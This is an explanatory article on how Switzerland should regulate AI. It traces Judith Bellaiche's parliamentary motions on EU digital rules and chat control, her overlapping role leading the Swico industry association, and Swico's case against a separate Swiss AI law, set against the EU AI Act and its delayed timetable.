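# Judith Bellaiche on how Switzerland should regulate AI

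## Judith Bellaiche's two roles: member of parliament and head of a technology association

Judith Bellaiche is a Swiss lawyer, businesswoman and politician of the Green Liberal Party, a centrist party that combines environmental policy with support for markets. From 2019 to 2023 she represented the canton of Zurich in the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament. Throughout that time she also ran Swico, the trade association of Switzerland's information technology and internet companies. Her views on AI law carried weight because she could put demands to the government as a member of parliament and also spoke for many of the companies that would have to comply with any resulting rules.

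While Bellaiche sat in parliament, the European Union (EU) was negotiating its AI Act, a law that sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is. Switzerland is not in the EU and has no vote on EU law, but Swiss companies that sell into the EU have to follow it. The Federal Council, the seven-member Swiss government, had not yet settled on its own approach. Bellaiche left parliament before the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its AI convention in 2024, and before the Federal Council chose its approach in February 2025.

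### From Kilchberg to Bern, and out of Swico

Bellaiche was born in Lille in 1971 and holds Swiss and French citizenship. She studied law at the University of Basel, took an executive MBA at the University of St Gallen, worked in finance for several years and then co-founded a business. Her political career began in Kilchberg, a municipality on Lake Zurich, where she spent eight years on the local council and ran the department for construction, real estate and planning. In 2011 she won a seat in the Zurich cantonal parliament and later served on its committee for the economy and taxes. Technology was then one of several economic issues that interested her.

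That changed in 2019, when Bellaiche succeeded Jean-Marc Hensch as managing director of Swico in May and the Green Liberals nominated her for the National Council on 25 June, in fifth place on their Zurich list. According to Organisator's *Swico Geschäftsführerin für den Nationalrat nominiert* (2019), a notice in a Swiss management magazine, her election would give Swico strong representation in the federal parliament. The association's president, Andreas Knöpfli, welcomed the candidacy and said Swico could make good use of "reinforcement" in Bern. In the notice, which does not mention AI, Bellaiche's stated aims are to secure a firm place for digitalisation on the political agenda, promote "progressive" conditions for innovation, and defend the industry's voluntary recycling system for electronic devices.

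Bellaiche's campaign overlapped with her job at Swico from the start. Swico issued its own press release in French about her candidacy and gave her office email address as a contact for questions. Anyone who voted for her in October 2019 could therefore have known that she worked for Swico.

Swico has more than 750 members, including established companies and start-ups, and represents their interests in politics, business and society, according to its position paper on AI, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Schweiz* (2024). Some members develop AI systems, while others sell, host or simply use them. The 2019 press release lists hardware, software, hosting, IT services, consulting and digital marketing, as well as neighbouring trades such as home automation, photography and printing. Swico's director therefore has to find positions that both a software developer and a printing company can accept,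 and these may not match what any one large AI company would want.

Bellaiche has left Swico, though some online biographies still list her as its managing director. Moneycab, a Swiss business news site, reported on 28 February 2024 that she had decided to step down after about five years. Jon Fanzun was named as her successor on 17 May, with a start date of 1 August. The position paper on AI appeared in July, before Fanzun started. Swico's president, Adrian Müller, and its head of legal and public affairs, Simon Ruesch, signed the foreword, and Bellaiche's name is not on the paper. The paper is evidence of Swico's views that summer, which Bellaiche may well have shared.

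In January 2024, while Bellaiche was still in charge of Swico, Moneycab published an announcement of a leaflet on the ethics of generative AI from the association's "Digital Ethics Circle". This was about six weeks before the news of her departure. She had already left parliament by then, so the leaflet belongs to Swico's record rather than to her work as a legislator.

Bellaiche has stayed close to the industry since. She joined the board of the Swiss Venture Club, an entrepreneurs' network, and in 2025 the board of the cooperative behind the insurer Mobiliar (La Mobilière in French). Her term at the cooperative runs to 2028 (La Mobilière, 2026). She also previously sat on the boards of SIZ AG and Evoleen AG, according to OnlineInfo.ch (2026), which compiles commercial register entries.

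By May 2026, Bellaiche was president of asut, the Swiss telecommunications association, which is her post most relevant to digital policy. IT Reseller's *Christine Antlanger-Winter, Allen Cao und Kenneth Ong neu im Asut-Vorstand* (2026) reported that month that asut had new board members from Google, Huawei and Ericsson and a revised strategy centred on digital infrastructure. Bellaiche argued that politicians and the public do not yet understand well enough how important that infrastructure is. The association sees itself as a mediator between technology, politics and society, a role similar to the one she had played at Swico.

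### What a member of parliament can do about AI

The Swiss parliament has two chambers with equal powers. Voters in each canton elect members to the 200-seat National Council, where larger cantons have more seats. The 46-seat Council of States has two members from most cantons and one from a few. A member of parliament who wants the government to act on AI can use several instruments, some much stronger than others.

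| Instrument | What the member asks for | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | The Federal Council must propose a law or take a measure | Both chambers |
| Postulate | The Federal Council must examine a question and report | One chamber |
| Interpellation | The Federal Council must answer questions | Nobody |

An interpellation is the easiest to file and changes the least. The government replies, usually in writing, and the chamber may debate the reply, but nobody has to act on it. It can still put the government's position on record, for instance on whether existing law covers a particular use of AI. A postulate produces a report, which can inform a later law or delay the matter for a year or two.

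The motion is the strongest and slowest of the three. A member files a text with a short statement of reasons, and the Federal Council replies in writing, recommending that parliament accept or reject it. The recommendation is not binding, but if the government supports a motion and no member objects, the National Council can pass it without a debate. If the government opposes it, the member who filed it has to win a majority against the advice of the ministers who would carry it out.

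The author's chamber votes first, and the motion fails if that chamber rejects it. If the motion passes, a committee of the other chamber examines it before that chamber votes. A second approval makes it binding. If the second chamber amends the text, the first chamber must accept the amended version or drop the motion. A member's motion can also lapse without a vote if the chamber fails to deal with it within two years, or if the author leaves parliament and no colleague takes it over.

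Even a successful motion is only an instruction to the Federal Council. If it calls for a law, the Federal Council has to draft one, and the draft then goes through both chambers like any other bill. Opponents can force a popular vote on the result by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days. Getting from a member's idea to a law in force takes several years, which is a drawback for a technology that changes as quickly as AI. A member can bypass the government with a parliamentary initiative, which asks parliament to draft the law itself, but committees of both chambers normally have to agree before drafting starts.

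In 2021, Bellaiche submitted motion 21.3676, which asked for Switzerland to have a say in European digital rules. Her party, the Green Liberals, had won 16 of the 200 seats in the National Council in 2019 and had none in the Council of States during her term. She could submit a motion on her own, but every later step depended on other parties, whose members also had to argue for it in the Council of States.

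### Running a lobby from inside a part-time parliament

Members of the Swiss parliament may legally run an industry's lobby while in office. This is fairly common, though it would cause a scandal in many countries. The federal parliament is by tradition a part-time body, which the Swiss call a militia parliament. It meets for four ordinary sessions a year of about three weeks each, with committee meetings in between. Members receive an allowance and attendance pay, and many keep another occupation. The law bars federal judges and federal officials, among others, from holding a seat, but not the heads of private associations.

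Other prominent members of the National Council also led interest groups while Bellaiche served there. Markus Ritter was president of the Swiss Farmers' Union, and Pierre-Yves Maillard was president of the Swiss Trade Union Federation. Their organisations wanted very different things from the state.

The main safeguard is disclosure. The constitution requires members to vote without instructions and to make their ties to interest groups public. Under the Parliament Act, members must report their occupation, any employer, their seats on boards, and any lasting management or advisory work for interest groups when they take office and at the start of each year. They must also say whether activities outside their main occupation are paid, but not how much they earn. Parliament publishes the entries in a register that shows what kind of body each member sits on, such as a company board, a foundation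 council or the management of an association.

The version of the register that the Swiss Parliament publishes for the Council of States repeats an exception for professional secrecy under the criminal code, so practising attorneys can declare their profession without naming clients. This hardly matters for someone in Bellaiche's position, since the head of a trade association has a publicly known job and employer.

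When members speak in a debate on a bill that directly affects their personal interests, they must also disclose those interests, but they do not have to abstain. The Act requires members to withdraw in some cases when parliament supervises the government and the courts, but it expressly excludes the political representation of an association as a reason. In any case, it is doubtful that a general law on AI would directly affect the personal interests of Swico's director, since it would affect hundreds of member companies, and the director only through them.

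Critics of double roles think this is not enough. Transparency International Switzerland has long objected to the close ties between members and interest groups, and the website Lobbywatch compiles members' mandates for voters to see. GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption body, has pressed Switzerland to supervise members' declarations more closely.

Part of the objection is that an association's director with a seat in parliament has more access than an ordinary lobbyist. The lobbyist has to persuade a member to file a motion, whereas the director can write one, defend it in the chamber and vote on it. Bellaiche no longer has a seat, so as president of asut she needs a sitting member to do these things. Critics also worry about dependence, because a member whose salary comes from an association has a reason not to oppose it, and no register can show how often that reason decides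 a vote. Another concern is that technology companies can pay for a professional association, while people whose job applications or insurance claims are sorted by an AI system usually have nothing comparable.

Defenders reply that a part-time parliament is supposed to bring working knowledge into lawmaking. Few legislators know how a software company prepares for a new regulation, and without colleagues who do, they would rely more on the administration or on unelected lobbyists. Defenders add that a disclosed tie is better than a hidden one, and that farmers, unions and environmental groups also have representatives in parliament. RegHorizon's *Judith Bellaiche*, a speaker's biography from her time in parliament, likewise presents her industry ties as useful, saying that she "builds a bridge between politics and the industry" in the interest of society and the economy. It adds that she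 urged the government to take part in European discussions on regulation because she saw a gap opening between Switzerland and other economies.

The argument from openness supports Bellaiche up to a point, because Swico itself announced her candidacy and its president said publicly what the association hoped to gain. But a listener who knows about a member's two roles still can't tell from that alone which role a given demand comes from. Bellaiche's roles were especially hard to separate on digital policy, because in 2019 she promised voters better conditions for innovation, which Swico's members also wanted. A demand that served the industry could equally have reflected her own convictions and those of her party.

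## The motion for a Swiss voice in European digital rules

Bellaiche filed motion 21.3676 in 2021, while the EU was working on three large digital laws. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, had proposed the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act in December 2020. The first sets out how online platforms must deal with illegal content, and the second limits how the largest technology companies can use their position against smaller rivals. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states could still change all three.

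### What Bellaiche asked for, and the Federal Council's reply

The Swiss Parliament's *Ergänzung zur Tagesordnung* (2023), a supplement to the agenda of a later session, reprints Bellaiche's motion with her reasons and the government's answer. In its one-sentence operative text, she asked the Federal Council to work out a position on current European digital regulation, settle who in the government was responsible for it, and get actively involved "as a trading partner" on behalf of Swiss interests. She did not say what the position should be, so a government could have carried out the motion whether it wanted strict rules for AI or hardly any.

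She argued first that Switzerland relies so heavily on foreign companies for digital technology that it has lost far more real sovereignty there than in any other area of life. She added that the EU and other foreign lawmakers were making more and more rules that apply beyond their borders, and cited the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act and the planned regulation of AI as examples from the preceding months. In her view, Switzerland was only a "Zaungast", someone watching over the fence, and the Federal Council's position was unclear at best.

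Bellaiche argued that if Switzerland stayed out of the discussion, it could in practice only copy the finished laws. Swiss lawmakers have often done this even when no treaty required it, because companies that sell into the EU find it easier to follow one set of rules. She predicted that Switzerland would suffer a further "massive" loss of sovereignty, have no access to the EU's digital single market, and become insignificant as a place for digital business. She also thought time was short, because she expected the EU to pass the two platform laws that December.

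Bellaiche's argument treats dependence on foreign companies and dependence on European rules as the same problem. Many of the foreign companies on which Switzerland relies are American, and being heard in Brussels would not have given the country its own cloud providers or search engines. The two are connected, though, because the EU was writing the Digital Markets Act to restrain those companies, and a small country with little power over them has an interest in how a large market uses its power. Her comparison with every other area of life is harder to defend, because she offered no measure of sovereignty to check it against.

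The Federal Council recommended rejecting the motion. It pointed to the digital strategy that the Commission had presented in February 2020. The strategy had since grown to more than 30 measures, most of them at an early stage. In September 2020 the Federal Council had committed to following the strategy and analysing its effects. A coordination group inside the administration, led by the Federal Office of Communications and the foreign ministry's State Secretariat, had divided up responsibilities and carried out a first detailed analysis in March 2021. The Federal Council learned the results on 30 June, and the communications office published the analysis in early July.

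The analysis found that the EU's plans would affect Switzerland, but that nobody could yet estimate how much. The Federal Council therefore saw no immediate need to act. It promised to keep watching, to work out positions "where necessary", and to seek closer cooperation with the EU so that Switzerland could benefit from a European data space and digital single market. It believed it had already largely met the motion's concerns.

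That was true of one of the three demands, since the coordination group did settle who was responsible. But promising to take positions where necessary is much weaker than taking one, and following a law closely is not the same as trying to change it. The government's timing is also open to criticism. It wanted to wait until the EU had worked out the details before judging the effects on Switzerland, but an outsider has the best chance of influencing a law before then. The reply makes sense if the aim is to adapt to EU law without wasted effort, but Bellaiche wanted Switzerland to try to influence that law.

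### Two votes in 2023

The National Council did not take up the motion until its special session of May 2023, about two years after Bellaiche had filed it. It was one of 40 proposals on a list from the economics ministry's field. The government supported only two of them, identical texts on the true costs of farm products. Proposals that wait this long can lapse. Another on the list was a resubmission of a 2019 motion that had lapsed after two years without a debate.

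The chamber adopted Bellaiche's motion against the government's advice. digitalswitzerland, an association separate from Swico that promotes digitalisation across industries, supported the motion throughout. Its *Weitere Geschäfte mit Digitalbezug* (2023) welcomed the decision under a headline that used her image of the onlooker at the fence. By the end of August, the responsible committee of the Council of States had also approved the motion, according to digitalswitzerland's *Ausblick Herbstsession Ständerat*.

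The Council of States nevertheless rejected the motion in its autumn session, as digitalswitzerland's *Rückblick Herbstsession Ständerat* recorded on 2 October 2023. The rejection was final, and it was unusual if digitalswitzerland had reported the committee's decision correctly, because the chamber usually follows its committees. The association regretted the result but did not explain it. One plausible reason is that the Federal Council's claim to be doing the work already had become easier to believe after two more years of monitoring. Another is that two of the three laws Bellaiche had named were by then in force.

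Descriptions of the motion changed over time, which affects how far it can be called a motion about AI. In May 2023 digitalswitzerland mentioned only the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. Its two autumn summaries added the EU AI Act and said that the Federal Council should get involved "where possible", a qualification that Bellaiche had not made. Her operative text names no EU law, and AI appears only once, in the reasons, as the last of three examples. So she raised the planned AI law with the government as early as 2021, well before ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday politics, but did not single it out. The autumn summaries probably reflect what interested people in 2023.

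### How much influence a non-member could have had

Switzerland could never have voted on these laws, so Bellaiche's case depends on what a country can achieve without a vote. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein have no vote either, but they belong to the EU's single market through the European Economic Area, and their experts advise the Commission while it prepares new laws for that market. In return, they have to adopt most of those laws. Swiss voters rejected joining the European Economic Area in 1992, and Switzerland has no general right to advise the Commission in this way on digital legislation.

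Switzerland did have weaker ways to influence EU rules. The Commission consults the public before and after it proposes a law, and foreign governments can submit comments like anyone else. Swiss diplomats can take a concern to a member state that shares it. Switzerland's standards bodies also sit in the European organisations that write technical standards, which are important for AI because companies can use them to show that a product complies with the law. However, private experts do much of that work and could start it without a motion.

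The motion came at a bad time politically, since the Federal Council had broken off years of negotiations with the EU over a framework agreement for their relations in May 2021, and the EU had little reason to do Switzerland favours. Bellaiche perhaps chose the phrase "as a trading partner" with this in mind, since trade was Switzerland's best argument. But a trading partner gets a hearing mainly when it has something specific to offer or request, and her motion specified neither.

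By 2023 Switzerland had missed most of its chance to influence the EU's digital rules. The EU had finished both platform laws in the autumn of 2022, later than Bellaiche had expected but still about half a year before the National Council voted on her motion. Only the AI Act was still being negotiated. The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023, and the negotiators reached a political agreement in December. If the Council of States had approved the motion in September, the Federal Council would have had less than three months to form a position and find someone in Brussels willing to consider it, so the motion was very unlikely to lead to a serious change in the AI Act.

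Even then, the motion would have had some use. Bellaiche had written about European digital regulation in general, so it would also have covered guidelines, technical standards and laws still in draft. Swiss companies would also have learned from a published position whether their government meant to copy the EU's rules or go another way, and publishing one required no cooperation from the EU. Bellaiche was right about the problem in 2021, but a motion was too slow to influence the laws she named.

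### Protection from the scanning of private messages

Bellaiche's other motion on EU law concerned a single proposal, a law against the sexual abuse of children that the Commission presented in May 2022. The law would allow authorities to make messaging services search their users' communications for abuse material. Opponents, who call it "chat control", object that the search would cover people who are not suspected of anything and would undermine encryption. Supporters answer that abusers use private channels because the police cannot see into them, and that voluntary searches by companies miss too much.

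In motion 22.4113, Bellaiche asked the Federal Council to protect the privacy of people in Switzerland if the law came into force. digitalswitzerland's *Ausblick Sommersession 2023 Nationalrat* (2023) listed the motion with a recommendation to reject it, though the association itself welcomed the idea in case the EU went ahead. The National Council nevertheless passed the motion on 25 September 2023 by 144 votes to 24, with 21 abstentions. The roll call, the Swiss Parliament's *Chat-Kontrolle. Schutz vor anlassloser dauernder Massenüberwachung* (2023), shows support from nearly every side.

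| Parliamentary group | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss People's Party | 52 | 1 | 0 |
| Social Democrats | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre | 24 | 3 | 0 |
| Green Liberals | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Greens | 9 | 0 | 20 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 6 | 20 | 1 |
| Total | 144 | 24 | 21 |

No Social Democrat and only one member of the Swiss People's Party voted against the motion, although the Social Democrats favour closer ties with the EU and the People's Party opposes them. A motion to keep an EU surveillance law from affecting Swiss phones could appeal to both parties for different reasons. The main opposition came from FDP.The Liberals, a party with close links to business, so Bellaiche was not simply voting with pro-business politicians. Most of the Greens abstained.

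The motion still needed the approval of the Council of States, and Bellaiche's request applied only if the EU's law took effect.

The two motions are compatible, even though one seeks a hearing from the EU and the other seeks distance from it, because a country that has failed to influence a law may still want to limit its effects at home. The second motion has a stronger legal basis, since private communication is protected by both the Swiss constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Switzerland whatever the EU decides. The first motion's appeal to trading interests has no comparable legal support.

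Protection would still be difficult in practice. A chat between someone in Zurich and someone in Munich spans two legal systems, and a service that scans it in Munich also reads what the person in Zurich wrote. The Federal Council could forbid scanning on Swiss territory or negotiate an exception, but it could not stop an EU authority from giving orders to a company with users in Germany. A provider might then face one law that requires scanning and another that prohibits it. Bellaiche's first motion had raised this problem of foreign rules affecting Switzerland, and influencing the EU's text early would have been the better remedy.

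### AI in the Green Liberal paper and in parliament, spring 2023

The Green Liberals' parliamentary group set out its view of digital policy in *Für eine chancenorientierte Digitalisierung* (Grünliberale, 2023) on 7 May 2023, within days of the National Council's vote on the first motion. The paper gives the group's position, not necessarily Bellaiche's own, but parts of it are very close to her work. The group rejects mass surveillance that is "anlasslos" (without specific cause) and "dauernd" (permanent), two adjectives she had used in the title of motion 22.4113.

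The caucus was in no hurry to regulate AI and welcomed the fact that worries about the technology had not led to excessive regulation in Switzerland. It thought some uses might need rules in the medium term, such as autonomous weapons, which it saw as a danger to human rights. Wherever possible, though, it wanted lawmakers to regulate unwanted results or harm rather than particular applications and technologies, which it called the proven approach of technology-neutral regulation. It thought this approach might even attract developers of "ethical and sustainable" AI to Switzerland, and wished the Federal Council would take more interest in the possibility.

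Technology-neutral law has an advantage when the technology changes every few months. A ban on unfair discrimination in hiring applies to both a manager and a program that ranks applicants, so parliament need not amend it when a new kind of program appears. But somebody has to notice the harm, and a rejected applicant who does not know that a program sorted the applications can hardly complain about how it did so.

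The caucus partly answered this in its chapter on privacy. It wanted companies to be open about where they use algorithms, how these work, what they are for and which data they rest on. It did not want companies to publish all their algorithms, because it considered this pointless and incompatible with economic freedom. It also held that what applies to companies applies especially to the state. These are fairly demanding rules about a particular technology, so the caucus was less neutral towards technology than its chapter on regulation suggests.

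The motion's complaint about foreign law resembles Bellaiche's of 2021. The Grünliberale argued that the Commission was introducing digital rules at an "impressive" pace, and that some of them applied to people and companies in Switzerland and occasionally conflicted with Swiss law. They named the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act, chat control and the American Cloud Act, which can oblige US providers to hand over data they store abroad. They did not name the EU AI Act, although Bellaiche had mentioned the draft two years earlier. The caucus asked for a quick solution to these conflicts so that companies would know which law to follow. It did not ask for a Swiss AI law or for Switzerland to adopt the EU's.

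Other proposals in parliament that spring dealt with AI much more directly. The law firm Härting described several of them in an overview that also covers motion 21.3676. Proposal 23.3563, from the special session in May, called for rules on deepfakes (artificial images, video or sound that imitate real people). Two postulates from the same session concerned a public register of AI systems, one for federally owned companies and one for the federal administration. Proposals 23.3147, 23.3201 and 23.3583 concerned gaps in the law on AI, how the government meant to close them, and how clearer law could promote innovation.

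The Federal Council answered these last three by referring to work already under way in Switzerland and abroad and saying that it would be able to state clearly by 2024 what needed doing. Both changes to individual laws and general rules for AI were possible. The government was still asking members to wait, but it had now committed to an answer, which it had not done in its 2021 reply to Bellaiche. This was partly because several members were asking about AI at once by 2023, and partly because their questions were narrower. Bellaiche had asked about the whole of European digital policy, and the government could reply by describing a coordination group.

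In a further question, 23.1011, a member asked about AI in the energy supply. The Federal Council conceded that it had no overview of the systems in use and only limited powers to demand one. It left the energy companies to weigh the risks and benefits. This is awkward for the Green Liberals' approach, because a state that regulates by results needs some way to find out what they are.

In Härting's view, AI conflicts with existing data protection law at many points. Developers gather large amounts of data, although the law limits them to what they need, and they reuse it for purposes that the people concerned never heard of. The firm also counted AI applications in general as automated individual decisions, which must be disclosed to the person affected under the revised Data Protection Act. That is too broad, because the duty applies only when a machine alone makes a decision with legal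 or similarly serious consequences. It covers a program that refuses someone a loan without human involvement, but not one that drafts an email. For decisions like the loan refusal, Switzerland already had a technology-neutral rule of the kind the Green Liberals preferred.

Härting described the spring proposals by number and subject but did not say who submitted them, so its overview does not connect Bellaiche with any of them. Her clearest reference to AI law in a parliamentary text remains the one example in the reasons for her 2021 motion.

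## Swico's case against a separate Swiss AI law

In its position paper of July 2024, Swico argued that Switzerland should not pass a law specifically on AI. Adrian Müller and Simon Ruesch signed the foreword, and the argument is theirs and the association's, not Bellaiche's. She and Ruesch did overlap at Swico. Moneycab reported on 9 February 2024 that he was strengthening the association's management, and less than three weeks later that she was leaving. Swico based much of its case on a comparison with the EU AI Act, which was about to enter into force.

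### How the EU AI Act reaches a company in Zurich

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. It allows high-risk uses, for instance in hiring or lending, under strict conditions. Providers of limited-risk systems such as chatbots mainly have to tell people they are dealing with a machine, and minimal-risk systems such as spam filters carry almost no duties. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT after the first draft of 2021. VISCHER's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a commentary by a Swiss law firm, cites an estimate that only 5 to 10 percent of AI systems are high-risk. The firm describes the Act as mainly product regulation, like the rules for medical devices.

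A Swiss company can come under the EU AI Act by selling an AI system in the EU, selling another product there that contains one, or generating AI output that someone uses in the EU (Vasella, Schneider and colleagues, 2026, *Cybersecurity 2026*).

Suppose a company in Zurich develops software that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and sells it under its own name to an employer in Munich. Under the EU AI Act, the company is a "provider" because it developed the system and put it on the EU market, and the employer is a "deployer" because it uses the system. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, so the company must set up risk and quality management, check its training data for bias, write technical documentation and declare that the system conforms to the Act. It must also appoint a representative in the EU and register the system in an EU database. The employer has to follow the company's instructions,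 tell applicants about the system and have a competent person supervise it. A rejected applicant can ask the employer what part the system played in the decision.

If the company instead runs the software in Zurich and sends the employer only a ranked list, the output is still used in the EU. VISCHER sees a possible loophole here, because the Act defines a provider as someone who supplies the EU market, but thinks lawmakers clearly meant to cover such cases. Building on another company's model does not exempt the company either, since anyone who uses a general chatbot to analyse CVs in the EU can become the provider of a high-risk system. An employer in Basel who uses the software to fill a job there is probably outside the Act, even if some applicants live in Germany, because in VISCHER's view the Act does not cover every system that affects someone in the EU.

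### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some of them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Euronews (2025) reported that the full rules for analysing CVs, evaluating exams and assessing loan applications would move from August 2026 to December 2027. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the regulation enacting the delay, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

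| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to identify chatbots |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into products |

The Zurich company therefore has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk requirements. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to give companies the technical standards and guidelines before the requirements apply.

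When the EU loosened the Act, it also banned further uses and gave the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Another change extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This could help the Zurich company, because without data on ethnicity it can hardly test whether its software disadvantages an ethnic group.

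### Gaps in existing Swiss law

Swico says people everywhere have much the same concerns about AI, including opaque decisions, discrimination, manipulation, liability and privacy. It argues that Swiss law already largely deals with these, citing the Data Protection Act, the bans on discrimination in the constitution and criminal law, the protection of personality rights, the law against unfair competition, and labour law. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, adds contract law and liability for negligence and defective products.

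The paper's best example is surveillance. Even without an AI law, the Federal Supreme Court has ruled that automated searches for vehicles seriously interfere with people's right to control their own data, so the authorities may use them only under strict conditions.

But that case concerned the state, and the constitution's ban on discrimination mainly binds the state too. Switzerland has no general law against discrimination by private employers. If the Basel employer's software ranks older applicants or people with foreign names lower, they can try to rely on their personality rights, but few such claims have succeeded. The Gender Equality Act does forbid employers to reject someone because of their sex. However, it does not ease the burden of proof in hiring cases, although it does for pay and dismissal, and it caps compensation for rejected applicants at three months' salary.

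Transparency is another weak point, because the duty to disclose automated decisions does not apply when software only advises a recruiter. Manufacturers of recruitment software say that it only makes suggestions, but Sibylle Peuker, who teaches digital ethics in Zurich, told the business newspaper Handelszeitung that she expected recruiters to rely on it more and more if it was convenient or saved time (Mair, 2020, *Moral für Roboter*). She pointed out that even Amazon had failed to stop its own system from disadvantaging women and had switched it off.

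The Social Democrats (SP Schweiz) raised the same problems two months after Swico's paper. In their *Positionspapier Regulierung von KI Systemen* (2024), they ask how to prevent discrimination when employers recruit with biased AI, and how people can challenge a system's decision on a job or a loan. The Federal Office of Communications' *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025) counts the transparency and traceability of AI-based decisions among the "new legal challenges".

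Swico had cited experts for its view that algorithmic systems do not usually create completely new challenges. Its source was a November 2021 position paper by Florent Thouvenin and colleagues, published a year before ChatGPT came out. The view may still be right, but a paper that old is weak support for a claim about the AI of 2024.

### Amendments and self-regulation

Swico wants Switzerland to close any remaining gaps by amending existing laws. The Green Liberals' argument for technology-neutral law supports this, though the paper does not use it. VISCHER reads the AI Act as covering systems that work at least partly from training, but not those that only follow rules written by people. A program that has learned to reject job applicants over 50 is therefore an AI system, while one with a fixed rule to reject them is not, though the applicants are rejected either way. A Swiss law against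 age discrimination in hiring would cover both programs.

Parliament would first have to pass such a law, though, and Swico does not name any statute that needs amending. It also complains that the legislative process is cumbersome, but that applies to amendments as much as to new acts. If the gaps are spread over several laws, fixing them one by one could take longer than passing a general law.

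Swico wants self-regulation to play a central role because companies can react faster than parliament. It wants lawmakers to step in only where self-regulation "unbestrittenermassen", or undisputedly, falls short. That is a very high bar, since the industry could prevent a law by disputing the need for it. The paper's examples include Swico's own code of conduct from January 2015, Anthropic's research into how its models work, and voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House. These may well improve products, but they give a rejected applicant in Basel no enforceable rights.

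The paper also cites Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, on Geneva's importance for AI, including remarks at the London summit of November 2023. Just after that summit, Rösti told the NZZ am Sonntag that he wanted regulation and an appeals body, but warned against hindering innovation, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland needs AI regulation, says communications minister* reported. The paper does not mention these comments. Rösti belongs to the right-wing Swiss People's Party, so support for some regulation was not confined to the left.

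### Innovation under the AI Act

Swico relies mainly on politicians to support its claim that the AI Act's bans and complexity hold back innovation. It quotes French President Emmanuel Macron, who warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented, and cites his economics minister, Bruno Le Maire, who wanted Europe to innovate before it regulated. France had its own AI companies to protect in the negotiations, and it approved the final text along with every other member state. The Act had not yet entered into force, so Swico could only predict its effects.

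The 2026 delay bears out part of the prediction, because the Act proved too complex to apply on schedule. But the law that delayed it also added bans, so the EU evidently did not think it had banned too much. VISCHER's lawyers also expected the Act to make innovation more expensive and keep small companies out of the market, though they welcomed the legal certainty it brings. *Regulation meets innovation*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), warns that AI is developing so fast that regulation itself is becoming a risk. The late addition of general-purpose models to the Act shows that AI can outpace a law even before the law is finished.

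The economic forecasts Swico cites do little to settle whether Switzerland should have a separate AI law. The consultancy PwC expected AI to add 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points to Switzerland's annual growth, and Accenture expected it to create 93 billion francs of additional value by 2030. As the paper presents them, neither forecast compares Switzerland with and without an AI law. PwC also assumed that companies and the government would take deliberate steps to adopt the technology. In a chart that Swico reprints, PwC calls for "clear, internationally aligned regulation" to make the country more attractive to companies that benefit from AI. Clear rules need not mean a separate AI law, but PwC evidently saw them as an advantage for business.

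### The American and British models

Swico saw a choice for Switzerland between putting risks first, like the EU, and putting opportunities and innovation first, like the United States and Britain. It preferred the second approach. It called the American approach much more pragmatic and pointed to President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which it described as setting priorities without specific rules, although the order did require developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests.

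President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and about six months after Swico's paper appeared. Swico could not have foreseen this, but the revocation shows a weakness of the model. A president can cancel an executive order immediately, so it gives companies much less of the legal certainty that Swico demanded.

American customers can face AI rules even though the United States has no general federal AI law. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias. The Zurich company would have to prepare for these audits if it wanted customers there.

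Britain is closer to what Swico had in mind. Its existing regulators apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress. But they can build on the Equality Act 2010, which forbids private employers to discriminate by age, race, disability and several other characteristics. American federal law also bans many kinds of discrimination in hiring. If Switzerland copied the British model without a comparable law, a rejected applicant would have much less protection than in Britain. The British model was also unsettled, as the Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models but then postponed the bill.

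### Swiss exporters and Swico's demands

A Zurich company that sells to customers in Munich has to follow the EU's AI Act whatever Switzerland decides. Going without a Swiss law doesn't reduce its compliance work for those sales, and mainly helps companies that sell only at home or outside the EU. But a Swiss law with different requirements would make exporters prepare for two sets of rules.

Swico accepts that a Swiss solution cannot be completely detached from international standards, and wants Switzerland to admit AI systems that already meet stricter EU requirements. It also opposes any "Swiss finish", meaning Swiss requirements that go beyond the EU's or differ from them. Copying the AI Act would give exporters one set of rules for both markets, but companies with no EU customers would also bear the full cost, and Switzerland would have copied a law that the EU amended within two years.

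SIX, the company that runs the Swiss stock exchange, supports a middle course. Its policy paper *AI Regulation in Switzerland* (2025) backs sector-specific rules, as Swico does, but also discusses gaps in the current framework and proposes alignment with the EU "where feasible".

Swico ends its paper with demands in four areas:

- **Law:** Switzerland should do without a pure AI technology law, follow selected national and international principles and best practices, and create room for innovation.
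- **Education:** The general public should have easy access to knowledge about digital technology, and AI in particular.
- **Science:** Universities, researchers and industry should work together more closely, with more investment in AI research and fewer obstacles.
- **Economy:** Switzerland should actively shape the future of AI and become a technology leader.

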